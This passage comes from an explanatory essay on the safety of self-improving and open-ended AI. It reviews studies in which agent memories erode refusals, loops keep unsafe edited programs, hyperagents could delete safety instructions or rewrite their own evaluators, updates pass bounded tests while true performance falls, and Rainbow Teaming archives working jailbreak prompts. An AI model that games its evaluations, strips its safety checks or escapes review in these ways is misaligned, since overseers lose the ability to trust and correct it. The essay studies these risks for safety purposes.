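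To test whether a longer prompt had caused this by distracting the model, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38%, compared with 51% with the memories it had built up during use. Retrieving more memories at a time also made behaviour less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

To find the cause, the researchers read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to complete a task but not when to stop. But on a benchmark of household tasks, in 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected formatting errors that had kept the agent from completing the harmful task. The outcome is just as harmful, but these agents had gained an ability rather than lost a safe habit. Some of the original safety was therefore due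 to incompetence, which any improvement might remove.

Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but it also made agents refuse harmless requests. Removing the memories is a more complete remedy, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes changes to the code and memory around a model as typically easier to reverse than changes to the model itself.

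### Why known failures persist

A self-improvement loop can undo a harmful change only if it stops using the faulty version once a test exposes it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how loops fail to do this. Language models repeatedly edited small permission-checking programs to make them run more efficiently. The study recorded separately whether each program took an unauthorised action and whether it completed the permitted work, so a program could not pass by refusing everything.

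Suppose the original program, called the founder, checks permission before every action. An edit saves money by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes version. The edited program passes every test. The service then introduces delegated permission, which someone further up the chain of delegation can revoke without changing the token. After such a revocation, the edited program keeps acting on the stored answer, while the founder would check again and find that permission was gone.

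When Zhang and colleagues introduced changes of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to miss permitted work instead, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All the programs had passed the full set of tests before the change, so the failures did not come from exploiting a weak score.

They then ran 48 searches using archive and selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, the search still selected an unsafe program after 100 edits, even though its archive contained a correct program. The unsafe programs had kept their high scores from the old rules. In a comparison that gave each method 60 edits, searches that rescored the archive under the new rules selected no programs that were unsafe on the original tests. On combinations of events that the searches had never used, 3 of the 48 programs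 selected with rescoring were unsafe, compared with 25 without it.

In a related experiment, all 22 unsafe programs stayed in use when the loop rechecked only the program that the model would edit next. Rechecking the program chosen to run removed them from use, even when the loop continued to edit unsafe code.

Failures can also persist when the rules stay the same. Let $A_g$ be the programs that pass the current tests at generation $g$, out of the running program $w_{g-1}$ and two proposed replacements. A common rule is

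$$w_g = \begin{cases} \text{the best program in } A_g & \text{if any program passes} \\ w_{g-1} & \text{if none passes} \end{cases}$$

A rule that replaces the current version only with a better one leaves an unsafe program running if both proposed replacements also fail. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed replacements for 42 failed programs. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's candidates failed in 6 cases, and all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed in 8. In each of these cases the rule kept an unsafe program, while restoring the founder was safe. That result follows almost directly from the design, because the founder was known to be correct. Still, the rule is easy to adopt by accident because it sounds cautious.

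Restoring the founder stops the harm but gives up the savings, so the loop still needs a repair. Three other models tried to repair the same 42 programs for six generations. When they edited the failed code, 14 programs were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when they edited the founder. The founder still contains the check that the failed code lacks, which probably makes a correct version easier to write. The advantage of editing the founder varied between models, and one model repaired all its programs either way.

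Safe loops kept much of the benefit of optimisation. In 288 matched comparisons, a loop with full testing from the start ended with correct programs that used over 43% less compute to run than the founder. So did a loop that could return to any older version that passed the current tests. These savings exclude the compute used for testing. If testing used as much compute as 10,000 requests to the founder, a program would have to serve about 23,000 requests to make up for it.

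The experiment assumes a correct founder, written rules that define every violation, and tests that apply those rules accurately. Permission checks can meet these conditions. For an assistant that should refuse harmful requests, there is no equally exact definition of a violation, and the first version may already be unsafe.

### When the improver can rewrite itself

The models that edited those programs never changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to suggest what an agent should change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

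Zhang and colleagues tested whether meta agents had become better at improving other agents. They took meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, held them fixed, and had them improve an agent that graded mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, the best graders had a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0% when the original meta agent did the rewriting. Transferring the evolved meta agent without its task agent gave 62%. Part of the gain may have come from a simple fix, since the starting grader scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, but the original meta agent usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds.

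Hyperagents can edit their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and records. The language model, the tasks and the official evaluator are outside the program they can edit. But the audit described earlier found that most violations in HyperAgents concerned evaluation code. These findings may be compatible, because hyperagents also write their own evaluation code, such as a tracker that compares scores across generations. A faulty tracker could misdirect later rewrites without changing the official score.

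The same applies to safety instructions. If a developer tells the meta agent to test each edit for harmful behaviour and stores that instruction in the editable program, a later version can delete it. If the check is slow, deleting it might look like an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated containers with no general network access, limited their time and memory, and logged every change. They warn that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that these safeguards may become strained or infeasible as systems grow more capable. They describe the problem as balancing the benefits of such systems against how much people are willing to trust them, and offer no guarantee of safety.

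In their results, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and they write that they have not established self-accelerating progress. But even a steady stream of edits can exceed what reviewers can read, so the worry about oversight remains. Making each version wait for a reviewer would let review keep up, but it would also limit the loop to the reviewers' speed.

### Updates that pass every test and still cause harm

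Even a perfectly reliable evaluator outside the loop can miss a decline. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove this for a benchmark with a time limit. The bounded score counts the tasks a program answers correctly within $T$ steps. The true score also counts correct answers that arrive later. For $2k$ tasks, they construct a series of programs in which program $i$ answers $i$ tasks quickly, $2k-2i$ tasks correctly but too late, and the remaining $i$ tasks wrongly. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

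| Update | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one late answer and makes another late answer wrong. The evaluator measures only the gain, so it correctly reports a higher bounded score every time. After $k$ updates, the program has gained $k$ points on the bounded score and lost half of its true score. No program in the series detects the test or tries to defeat it.

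The proof shows that such a series exists, but it doesn't show that a search is likely to find one. Moser and colleagues wrote the programs by hand and started with one that solves every task, but too slowly, which would be unusual in practice. Users may also prefer five answers on time to ten late ones, in which case the "true" score is the wrong measure. The limit on testing is the assumption that best matches real systems. If a safety test covers conversations of 20 messages, an update can improve the first 20 and make the sixtieth worse, and a later update can do the same.

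A test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend testing each update with a short limit and occasionally using a longer one. They do not determine how fast the true score could fall if the system learned the schedule.

### When to repeat a safety test

A safety test covers a particular combination of model, memory, tools, workflow and rules. A developer should repeat the test before deploying a change to any of these. The permission experiment shows that a change in the rules alone can make an unchanged program unsafe, so a risk certificate needs more than a fixed expiry date.

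An agent that adds a memory after every task would then need a test after every task. Developers could run fewer tests by holding new memories back and releasing them in batches, with a test before each release. That would also have given the refund agent's developers a chance to catch the bad lesson before the agent used it.

A short test can detect a large drop in the refusal rate. An agent that refuses 54.4% of harmful requests, like the one with the summarised strategies, has only a 0.2% chance of refusing ten independent requests in a row. An agent that refuses 95% would pass the same test 60% of the time, so detecting smaller drops requires the longer, less frequent test. Developers should compare each version with the original as well as with its parent, because a rule that allows a loss of two percentage points per update would allow the refusal rate to fall by 40 points in 20 updates.

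The test can stay outside the part that changes, as it did in the permission experiment and *Hyperagents*. The decision about which version runs has to stay outside too, because failing a program achieves nothing if the loop keeps running it. If a language model judges safety, it should be a fixed copy that the agent's training does not update.

Moser and colleagues point out that a system can learn to predict a hidden evaluator from that evaluator's decisions to accept or reject, so keeping a test outside the loop does not keep it secret. Someone therefore has to add new tests to replace the ones the system has learned to predict and to cover new rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future hyperagents could also modify their own evaluation process. Developers who allow this would need to run a separate test that the hyperagent cannot edit before releasing any version.

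## Open-ended search as a tool for safety testing

A changing system needs new tests, and an open-ended search could generate some of them. People tend to test for failures they already have in mind, but a search that rewards different kinds of failure can find others. If it runs before release, the developer still has time to fix them. Unlike selective discovery, which is meant to avoid ever testing a catastrophic artifact, this kind of search looks for bad outcomes on purpose, so it has to run where they do no damage.

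### Mapping a football program's mistakes

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) tested TiZero, a program that had learned simulated 11-a-side football over 45 days of training and clearly outperformed earlier methods. The paper's method, MADRID, uses MAP-Elites to collect starting positions from which TiZero plays badly.

Each artifact is a list of coordinates for the ball and 20 players (the game controls the goalkeepers). Two dimensions of the grid represent the ball's position and divide the pitch into 160 cells. The third dimension is a reference team that shows what TiZero could have done better. The 51 reference teams are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots that come with the game, so the full grid has 8,160 cells.

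MADRID scores a position by regret, as PAIRED does for mazes. The reference team $R$ and TiZero $T$ each play from the same position against TiZero:

$$\text{regret} = V(R,T) - V(T,T)$$

$V(A,B)$ is 1 if team $A$ scores, $-1$ if team $B$ scores, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps (a full game has 3,000). MADRID averages this value over four repetitions. For example, if the reference team scores in three repetitions and neither team scores in the fourth, its average is $0.75$. If TiZero takes its place, concedes in one repetition and never scores, its average is $-0.25$. The regret is the difference, $0.75 - (-0.25) = 1$.

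To create a new position, the search takes a stored one and moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.

On purely random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference teams, so random testing would have revealed little. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. A version of MADRID that kept the grid but generated every position from scratch performed worse, which suggests that building on earlier finds helped.

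Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the worst positions and found several recurring mistakes:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal without any pressure from the other team.
- Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an opponent who moved slowly with the ball.
- It shot from narrow angles, and ignored better-placed teammates whom even the easiest bot would have passed to.

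This list is more useful to a developer than an average score. But Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining to future work, so their experiment doesn't show that TiZero could learn to avoid these mistakes.

The regret score can miss mistakes that all the reference teams share. If none of the 51 teams can score from a position where a better team would, the regret score won't reveal the missed chance. Since 48 of them are versions of TiZero, they probably share some of its weaknesses.

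MAP-Elites also tends to keep lucky results, and averaging four repetitions only partly prevents this. A reference team that scores from a position half the time has a one in 16 chance of scoring in all four repetitions. Some positions may never occur in a match, because the search begins by placing the players at random.

### One model invents tests for another

A football pitch has coordinates, but nobody has a list of everything a language model can do. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have one model, the scientist, invent tasks for another, the subject. The loop resembles OMNI-EPIC:

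1. The scientist reads a random sample of archived tasks and writes a new one as a program, with instructions and a way to score the answer.
2. It checks how easily the subject solves the task, and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

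If a task has one correct answer, the program checks it. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges the answer.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left "dog" in place. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these particular failures matter less than whether the method works.

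At the end of the run, about 20% of proposed tasks were still new, so the search had not run out of things to test. Repeated runs gave similar collections, which Lu and colleagues take as a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups for the same subject, many of them more abstract. The signature therefore depends partly on the scientist, and runs with the same scientist may agree because they miss the same things. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientists.

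In a survey, people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their judgments of the answers agreed with the automatic scores at an F1 of 0.86, where

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

and $a$ is the number of answers that both accept, $b$ the number that only the automatic scorer accepts, and $c$ the number that only people accept. This leaves out answers that both reject, which are the failures the search is supposed to find. Suppose that out of 100 answers, both accept 60, only the scorer accepts 11, only people accept 9, and both reject 20. The F1 is 0.86, but the scorer has missed 11 of the 31 failures that people saw. The real scorer was also slightly too lenient, and it agreed with people less often on very difficult tasks.

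Lu and colleagues present one of GPT-4o's answers as an example of surprisingly good reasoning, but it may be a failure they missed. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. The front view shows a triangle on top of a square, and the side view shows a triangle on top of a rectangle. GPT-4o answered that the solid was a square pyramid, but a pyramid alone would look like a plain triangle from both directions. It also gave the pyramid's height as 3 units and the whole object's height as 5, without explaining the other 2.

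Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests. They tested only single text answers, so their results provide little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

### Searching by category of harm

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) uses MAP-Elites to search for prompts that lead a language model to respond unsafely. It sorts the prompts into a grid by risk category and style of request. One model writes variations on stored prompts, and another compares the target model's responses to decide which prompt stays in each cell.

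Earlier automated methods often produced many versions of the same attack. The grid forces the search to cover every combination of risk and style, and a prompt from one category can be a useful starting point for another. A version of the search that ignored prompts it had already found did worse.

More than 90% of the stored prompts succeeded against every model tested. The archive keeps only the most effective prompt found for each cell, so this figure is not the success rate for harmful requests in general. Automatic classifiers judged whether each prompt succeeded. They agreed with people on about 80% of a sample of 100 responses, and people agreed with one another on 83%.

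Samvelyan and colleagues report that retraining a model on the stored prompts made it more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of the search, without reducing its general ability or helpfulness. Further rounds are a fairly demanding test because the search can adapt to the retrained model. But they cover the same risk categories, so they don't test whether the model resists other kinds of harm.

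### Preparing for situations nobody foresaw

Some researchers hope that open-ended processes can also prepare a system for situations that no test includes. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect the problems they expect, train a single policy on them, and release it into a world that keeps changing. In the alternative, "diversify-and-filter", a process keeps generating varied solutions, and problems that arise later eliminate the ones that fail. Lehman and colleagues think evolution, science and market competition largely work this way.

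Their argument starts from the standard formalism of reinforcement learning, which assumes that the world does not change after training. Optimisation therefore rewards an agent for relying on whatever stays constant in training, and can make it more fragile when that changes. Suppose an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by their size and thickness. If it finds an unfamiliar kind whose size and thickness fall in between, its network will still classify it as edible or deadly, although the sensible choice is not to eat it.

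Evolution does not rely on that assumption. A lineage has to survive each change when it occurs, including changes caused by other organisms. Lehman and colleagues give the example of zebra mussels, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted native species.

Using varied policies also protects against every system failing at once. Lehman and colleagues point out that hundreds of self-driving cars with the same policy could fail on the same day in the same rare weather. If ten different policies each fail independently in 10% of new situations, all ten will fail together in one in ten billion situations, while ten copies of one policy will fail together in 10% of them. Policies with similar training would probably fail together at a rate somewhere in between.

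The mussels are weak evidence of general robustness, because nobody counted the species that travelled the same way and died. Evolution's way of filtering is a bigger problem for safety. Fragile lineages die out, but a car company can't choose between driving policies by waiting for fatal crashes. If it filters them in simulation instead, it tests them only on situations the simulator can produce.

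Lehman and colleagues classify automated attacks followed by retraining as "another round of anticipate and train". By that standard, Rainbow Teaming uses open-ended search but is not an example of diversify-and-filter. To their knowledge, no one has yet tried to solve the problem of unforeseen situations directly through open-endedness. Their argument is a reason to try the approach, but it still needs experimental support.

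### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that search for ways to fix known alignment failures. Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, work on one failure, such as deception. Each agent proposes a way to train a small model, trains it for about 30 minutes, and receives a score based on three to five benchmarks. The agents share their results and continue for up to 48 hours.

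For each of the ten failures in the study, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and it still worked on larger models. Anthropic, which published the study, says the fixes did not degrade capabilities. However, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the check was too imprecise to reject drops of that size.

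This is a directed search. The benchmarks set a fixed goal, and a run ends when time runs out or progress stops. The agents also explored less over time. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique.

In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated sufficiently novel. Benchmark scores were as good or better. In separate simulated conversations, however, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so novelty alone did not reliably improve the fixes.

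Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no score to improve when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark. A failure search could supply some of the missing tests. The agents would then depend on the search's judge, and if it wrongly flagged harmless behaviour as a failure, they could train that behaviour away.

### Failures outside the search

MADRID can miss many failures even when it fills its whole grid. It keeps one position per cell for each reference team, so if two mistakes occur with the ball in the same place, the archive may keep only one. It also cannot find a mistake that appears only after 128 steps.

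Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many failures remain. If one finds $n_1$ failures, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two searches find 100 and 80 failures, with 40 in common, the estimated total is 200. Together they have found 140, so about 60 remain undiscovered. But if both searches use language models with similar training, they will tend to find and miss the same failures, and the estimate will be too low.

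Searching for a model's failures can also help an attacker. Rainbow Teaming needs only a model's responses, not its internal workings, and the prompts it finds often work on other models too. A developer can use the archive of these prompts to repair a model before release, but anyone who obtains it has a collection of working attacks. Because an attacker needs only one prompt that still works, the developer has to fix all of the failures. Developers therefore have a reason to restrict access to the archive even if they publish the method.

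Sheth and colleagues call robustness an important argument in favour of open-ended methods, and suggest using them to test models and automate interpretability research. But they argue that the safety of the search itself still needs study, because the process that finds useful surprises can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Even a search for failures may run code that nobody has read, which is why Lu and colleagues ran their generated tasks in isolated containers.

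MADRID, Automated Capability Discovery and Rainbow Teaming each test a model that stays fixed during the search. Sheth and colleagues want developers of open-ended systems to test the whole process as it runs. For example, a developer could copy a search, add a known harmful artifact to the copy's archive, and count how many later artifacts inherit its fault. Testing the final agent alone could miss a fault that survived only in other lineages, which the search might return to later.

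## Whether open-endedness should be pursued

People who build open-ended systems and people who warn about them describe many of the same dangers, and some people do both. Jeff Clune, who worked on MAP-Elites, OMNI and the Darwin Gödel Machine, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on the safety of open-ended search, with Ecoffet and Lehman. The main disagreement is over whether to build such systems now, make them safe first, or look for another way to make discoveries.

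### A fast and dangerous route

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) compares ways of building general AI. On the "manual path", researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one, then work out how to combine them. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would instead learn the agents' architectures, their learning algorithms and the environments they learn in. Clune thinks this would leave researchers fewer components to find. He also notes that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-made ones as computing became cheaper. His main reservation is that an AI-GA may need too much computing to produce general AI before the manual path does.

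He cautiously concludes that even a 1% to 5% chance of AI-GAs producing general AI first would justify a corresponding share of research money. An AI-GA doesn't have to be open-ended, since it could stop once it passed a chosen test of intelligence. Conversely, a program that endlessly invented new music would be open-ended without producing general AI.

Clune calls this research more dangerous than the manual path of building AI piece by piece. A search might produce little of interest until someone adds the last missing component, so its developers might not know they had succeeded until afterwards. They would also have less control over the agents' values, and a brutally competitive world could favour violence and deceit. The agents would probably be harder to understand than a manually built machine, though Clune concedes that ordinary neural networks may become so opaque that the difference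 hardly matters.

He still favours the research, partly because he can't imagine society ignoring the fastest path to general AI. In 2026 he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI, and defended the decision in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance. He believes someone will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should help. He also cites safety uses such as Rainbow Teaming.

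If self-improving AI is inevitable, that is a good reason to work on its safety, but not to make it arrive sooner. *AI-GAs* asks society to invest substantially more, which would probably make self-improving AI arrive sooner. Clune writes that he struggles to think of a powerful technology that people didn't invent soon after they could. Human cloning may be an example, although it offers much less profit or military advantage than AI.

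### Superhuman AI and fixed data

Hughes and colleagues make the stronger claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition, such a system would outperform people at a wide range of tasks. People build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so the system would need to do that too. They doubt that training on a fixed dataset can teach this, because records of human invention seldom show how the ideas developed. In 2024, they also expected progress from scaling up such training to level off soon.

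This argument is about what superhuman AI would require and doesn't address whether anyone should build it. It may also overstate how much discovery depends on open-ended search. The model behind OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts worked on problems that people had given it, though choosing which problems are worth solving could still require something more open-ended.

Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safety methods may depend on how the system works. They also expect some problems to be unpredictable and solvable only once they appear, so they want a joint system of people and AI that becomes safer as it deals with new risks. That works for failures people can recover from, but if a search helps someone release a dangerous virus, people will be harmed before anyone can learn from the mistake.

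### What "before deployment" means

Sheth and colleagues changed their wording between versions. The 2025 title calls safety "essential", and they write that the risks "must be addressed for a safe and responsible deployment". The 2026 title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, explicitly puts safety before deployment.

The 2026 abstract is less definite than the paper's title. It says developers must address the challenges "preemptively", but then calls for an examination of the risks "before large-scale deployment". A company that listed a system's risks, found no remedy and released it to a thousand users would arguably meet the second demand but not the first. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the paper's authors works, comes close to the position of Hughes and colleagues when it says safety research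 must advance "alongside capabilities".

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Neither asks researchers to stop, and Hughes and colleagues also say that nobody should aim to build a powerful open-ended system before these problems are solved. Sheth and colleagues go further on enforcement. In 2025 they asked governments to require audits of "sufficiently capable" open-ended systems, but they gave no threshold. They define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system that keeps changing. An auditor could check for this ability, but a team could have it and still miss something harmful.

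### Discovery without an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would help with discovery without pursuing goals of its own. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both take account of uncertainty. If a researcher asked whether a drug would damage the liver, the system would give a probability based on all the theories it found plausible, but it would not try to get the drug tested or approved. The paper also suggests using the system as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would be harmful.

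Someone still has to choose and run the experiments, and if people do it, they limit the speed of discovery. A short program could instead query the Scientist AI for the most informative experiment, have a laboratory robot carry it out, and feed the result back. That loop would act in the world, even though the model only answers questions. The proposal's safety therefore depends on what people connect to the model. A model without goals could also give a malicious user instructions for making a toxin, so its answers would need restrictions too.

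Scientist AI matters to the wider dispute even if it turns out to be slower. Clune compares the benefits of self-improving AI with its risks. If a safer method could provide most of the same benefits, the extra benefits of open-ended agents would have to justify their extra risk.

### Too late or too early for limits

Sheth and colleagues' 2025 paper also mentions two sceptical views, without answering either in detail. One is that open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable, so safety mechanisms are futile. The other is that current systems are too weak to cause much harm, so safety work can wait.

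The first view does not distinguish limits on one system from limits on everyone who might build one. A developer can restrict a system's access without predicting what the system will produce. If no safeguard worked, that would be a reason not to run the system.

Limits on everyone are harder to enforce, and how much harder depends largely on the cost of computing. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Recursive committed about two-thirds of its funding to a single computing contract in July 2026. A regulator could find a contract that size. But Mirendil, another company working on self-improving AI, says that one employee with AI agents trained its first base model in three and a half months using less than $10 million of computing, according to 凤凰网's *狂揽80亿！前Anthropic员工押注RSI，谷歌英伟达都投了* (2026). Training a base model is different from running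 a self-improving research system, but if the latter became as cheap, rules that apply only to very large computing projects would miss many developers.

The view that it is too early has better evidence. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month, and hyperagents stopped improving much within a few hundred rounds. This is a good reason not to assume today's systems can surprise us forever. But the score exploits and lost refusals described earlier all came from bounded systems, so even systems that aren't fully open-ended can need safeguards. Waiting for clear danger would also leave little time to develop those safeguards if Clune is right that progress could come in a sudden jump.

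### The net-hazard argument

The case against pursuing open-endedness combines several of these concerns:

1. Open-ended search will give AI systems important capabilities that they would otherwise gain later or not at all.
2. People will find it harder to predict what those systems produce.
3. Methods for finding and containing harmful results will improve more slowly than the systems do.
4. Competition will lead developers to use the systems before those methods catch up.
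5. The expected harm will therefore be greater than the expected benefit.

The first four claims do not establish how large the harm or the benefit will be, so the conclusion needs another premise. Clune accepts much of the argument but still expects the benefits to outweigh the harm.

Developers can also wait instead of giving up the technology. Let $b$ be the benefit lost by waiting a year, $H$ the cost of a catastrophe, and $\Delta p$ the amount by which waiting reduces its probability. Waiting is worthwhile if

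$$\Delta p \cdot H > b$$

If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of benefits, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. The benefits are not trivial, since Clune has in mind children dying of leukaemia now. But the delay could leave the risk unchanged, or even increase it, if nobody uses the year to improve safety or a less careful rival takes the lead. So the case for waiting depends heavily on the claims about mitigation and competition.

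### Evidence for the claims

Small experiments support the claim about capability. Novelty search solved a maze that directed search failed to solve, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did better when it didn't always build on its highest-scoring agent. The evidence from leading AI companies is harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's recent advances and faster releases, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026). Faridi uses the term broadly, for any technique by which AI helps improve later versions of itself.

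Richard Socher, who leads Recursive, uses the term more strictly, only for AI that devises, implements and validates improvements without people, according to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*. By October 2026, no company had automated that whole process, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026). Neither definition requires a search without a fixed goal, so Kavukcuoglu's statement is weak evidence about open-endedness. A better test would give an open-ended system and a directed one the same computing budget and compare how they perform on unfamiliar tasks. If the open-ended system had no advantage, most of the reason to build it, or to fear it more than the directed one, would disappear.

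Recursive expects its advantage to "compound" as its research loops run autonomously, according to Amazon's announcement of their computing deal. Whether it does depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each of 20 rounds makes research 10% faster, research ends up 6.7 times as fast. If the first round adds 10% and each later round adds half as much as the last, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Developers could settle much of the disagreement about this by publishing the gain from each round, measured on tasks the loop never used.

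The claim that open-ended systems become harder to predict matters for safety only if their harms become harder to predict too. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters every month which rules the next month's artifacts will break. If the forecasts stayed accurate for a year while the artifacts became stranger, the claim would be a much weaker reason for concern about safety.

The evidence on mitigation is mixed. Rescoring the archive worked well in the permission experiment, but telling a coding agent to treat its memories only as reference material restored just some of the refusals it had lost. Rescoring could use an exact definition of a violation, and most harms have no such definition.

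Noeri, a start-up that raised $110 million for self-improving business software, says that a person must approve every change its system makes. That might let mitigation keep up with the system, but only if reviewers understand what they approve. Noeri could test this by secretly adding harmful changes to a test copy and recording how many the reviewers catch as their workload grows. A steady detection rate would be good evidence against the claim that mitigation must fall behind.

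### Competition and the pace of AI research

By mid-October 2026, companies working on recursive self-improvement had raised more than $3 billion in six months, by 虎嗅网's incomplete count. Recursive had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Recursive announced that the fastest path to superintelligence "will be realized" by AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, a stronger claim than Clune's "might" in 2019.

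Mirendil announced $1 billion in funding in November, 141 days after the $200 million round that Dina (2026) describes in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*. Inc. Russia reports that Discovery Loop, which Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean co-founded in August, raised $1.2 billion. Discovery Loop's agents propose and run experiments, starting with machine learning.

The companies' results are less clear than their funding. Dean says Discovery Loop's agents have completed more than 5,000 automated improvement cycles, but Inc. Russia notes that there is no evidence the agents can develop more powerful AI models entirely by themselves. Recursive said in July that its system could outperform years of human optimisation, but 虎嗅网 wrote in October that the company had not produced verifiable results.

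Funding on this scale shows that investors expect a valuable technology, but it is not evidence that its developers will neglect safety. The belief that an early lead will compound may be a more worrying sign, because a developer who holds it, rightly or wrongly, will expect a month's pause to set them back by far more than a month.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary,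 according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026).

These proposals matter to the net-hazard argument because evaluators inside a company could measure whether safeguards were keeping up, and coordination would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Meta's delay shows that competition doesn't always prevent a company from waiting. The claim about competition would be much weaker if several companies agreed on a safety test and kept delaying releases that failed it, and stronger if one company released a failed system and the others followed.

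This dispute is about automated AI research in general, and much of that research has fixed goals. Rules that covered only open-ended search would miss most of it. Such rules might also encourage developers to add a nominal goal to an otherwise open-ended system to avoid them.

### Simulations, research code and the outside world

The danger of open-ended search varies with what the search can affect, but the net-hazard argument treats all such search as one technology. Hughes and colleagues note that the danger is greater when a system acts immediately in its environment.

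| What the search does | What can go wrong before anyone reviews the result | What its developer should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in an isolated simulation | Wasted computing, or harm to simulated agents if they can suffer | That the isolation works, and that someone checks whatever leaves it |
| Writes and runs research code | Damage to the computers it uses, or a fault that spreads to later AI systems | That it cannot change its limits or its evaluator, and that reviewers catch planted faults |
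| Acts in the world | Deleted files, broken equipment or injured people | That other software can block harmful actions, and that people can stop it and undo its mistakes |

POET's walkers run obstacle courses in an isolated simulation, where a fall does no damage even if nobody predicted it. The argument for holding back such searches is weak unless people plan to use the results elsewhere. However, isolation does not address a concern Clune raises in *AI-GAs*. Natural evolution caused enormous animal suffering, and a search modelled on it might make virtual agents suffer too if they could feel pain. Nobody knows how to tell whether an artificial agent can suffer. POET's simple walkers seem unlikely to, but a search for general intelligence would aim to produce far more complex minds.

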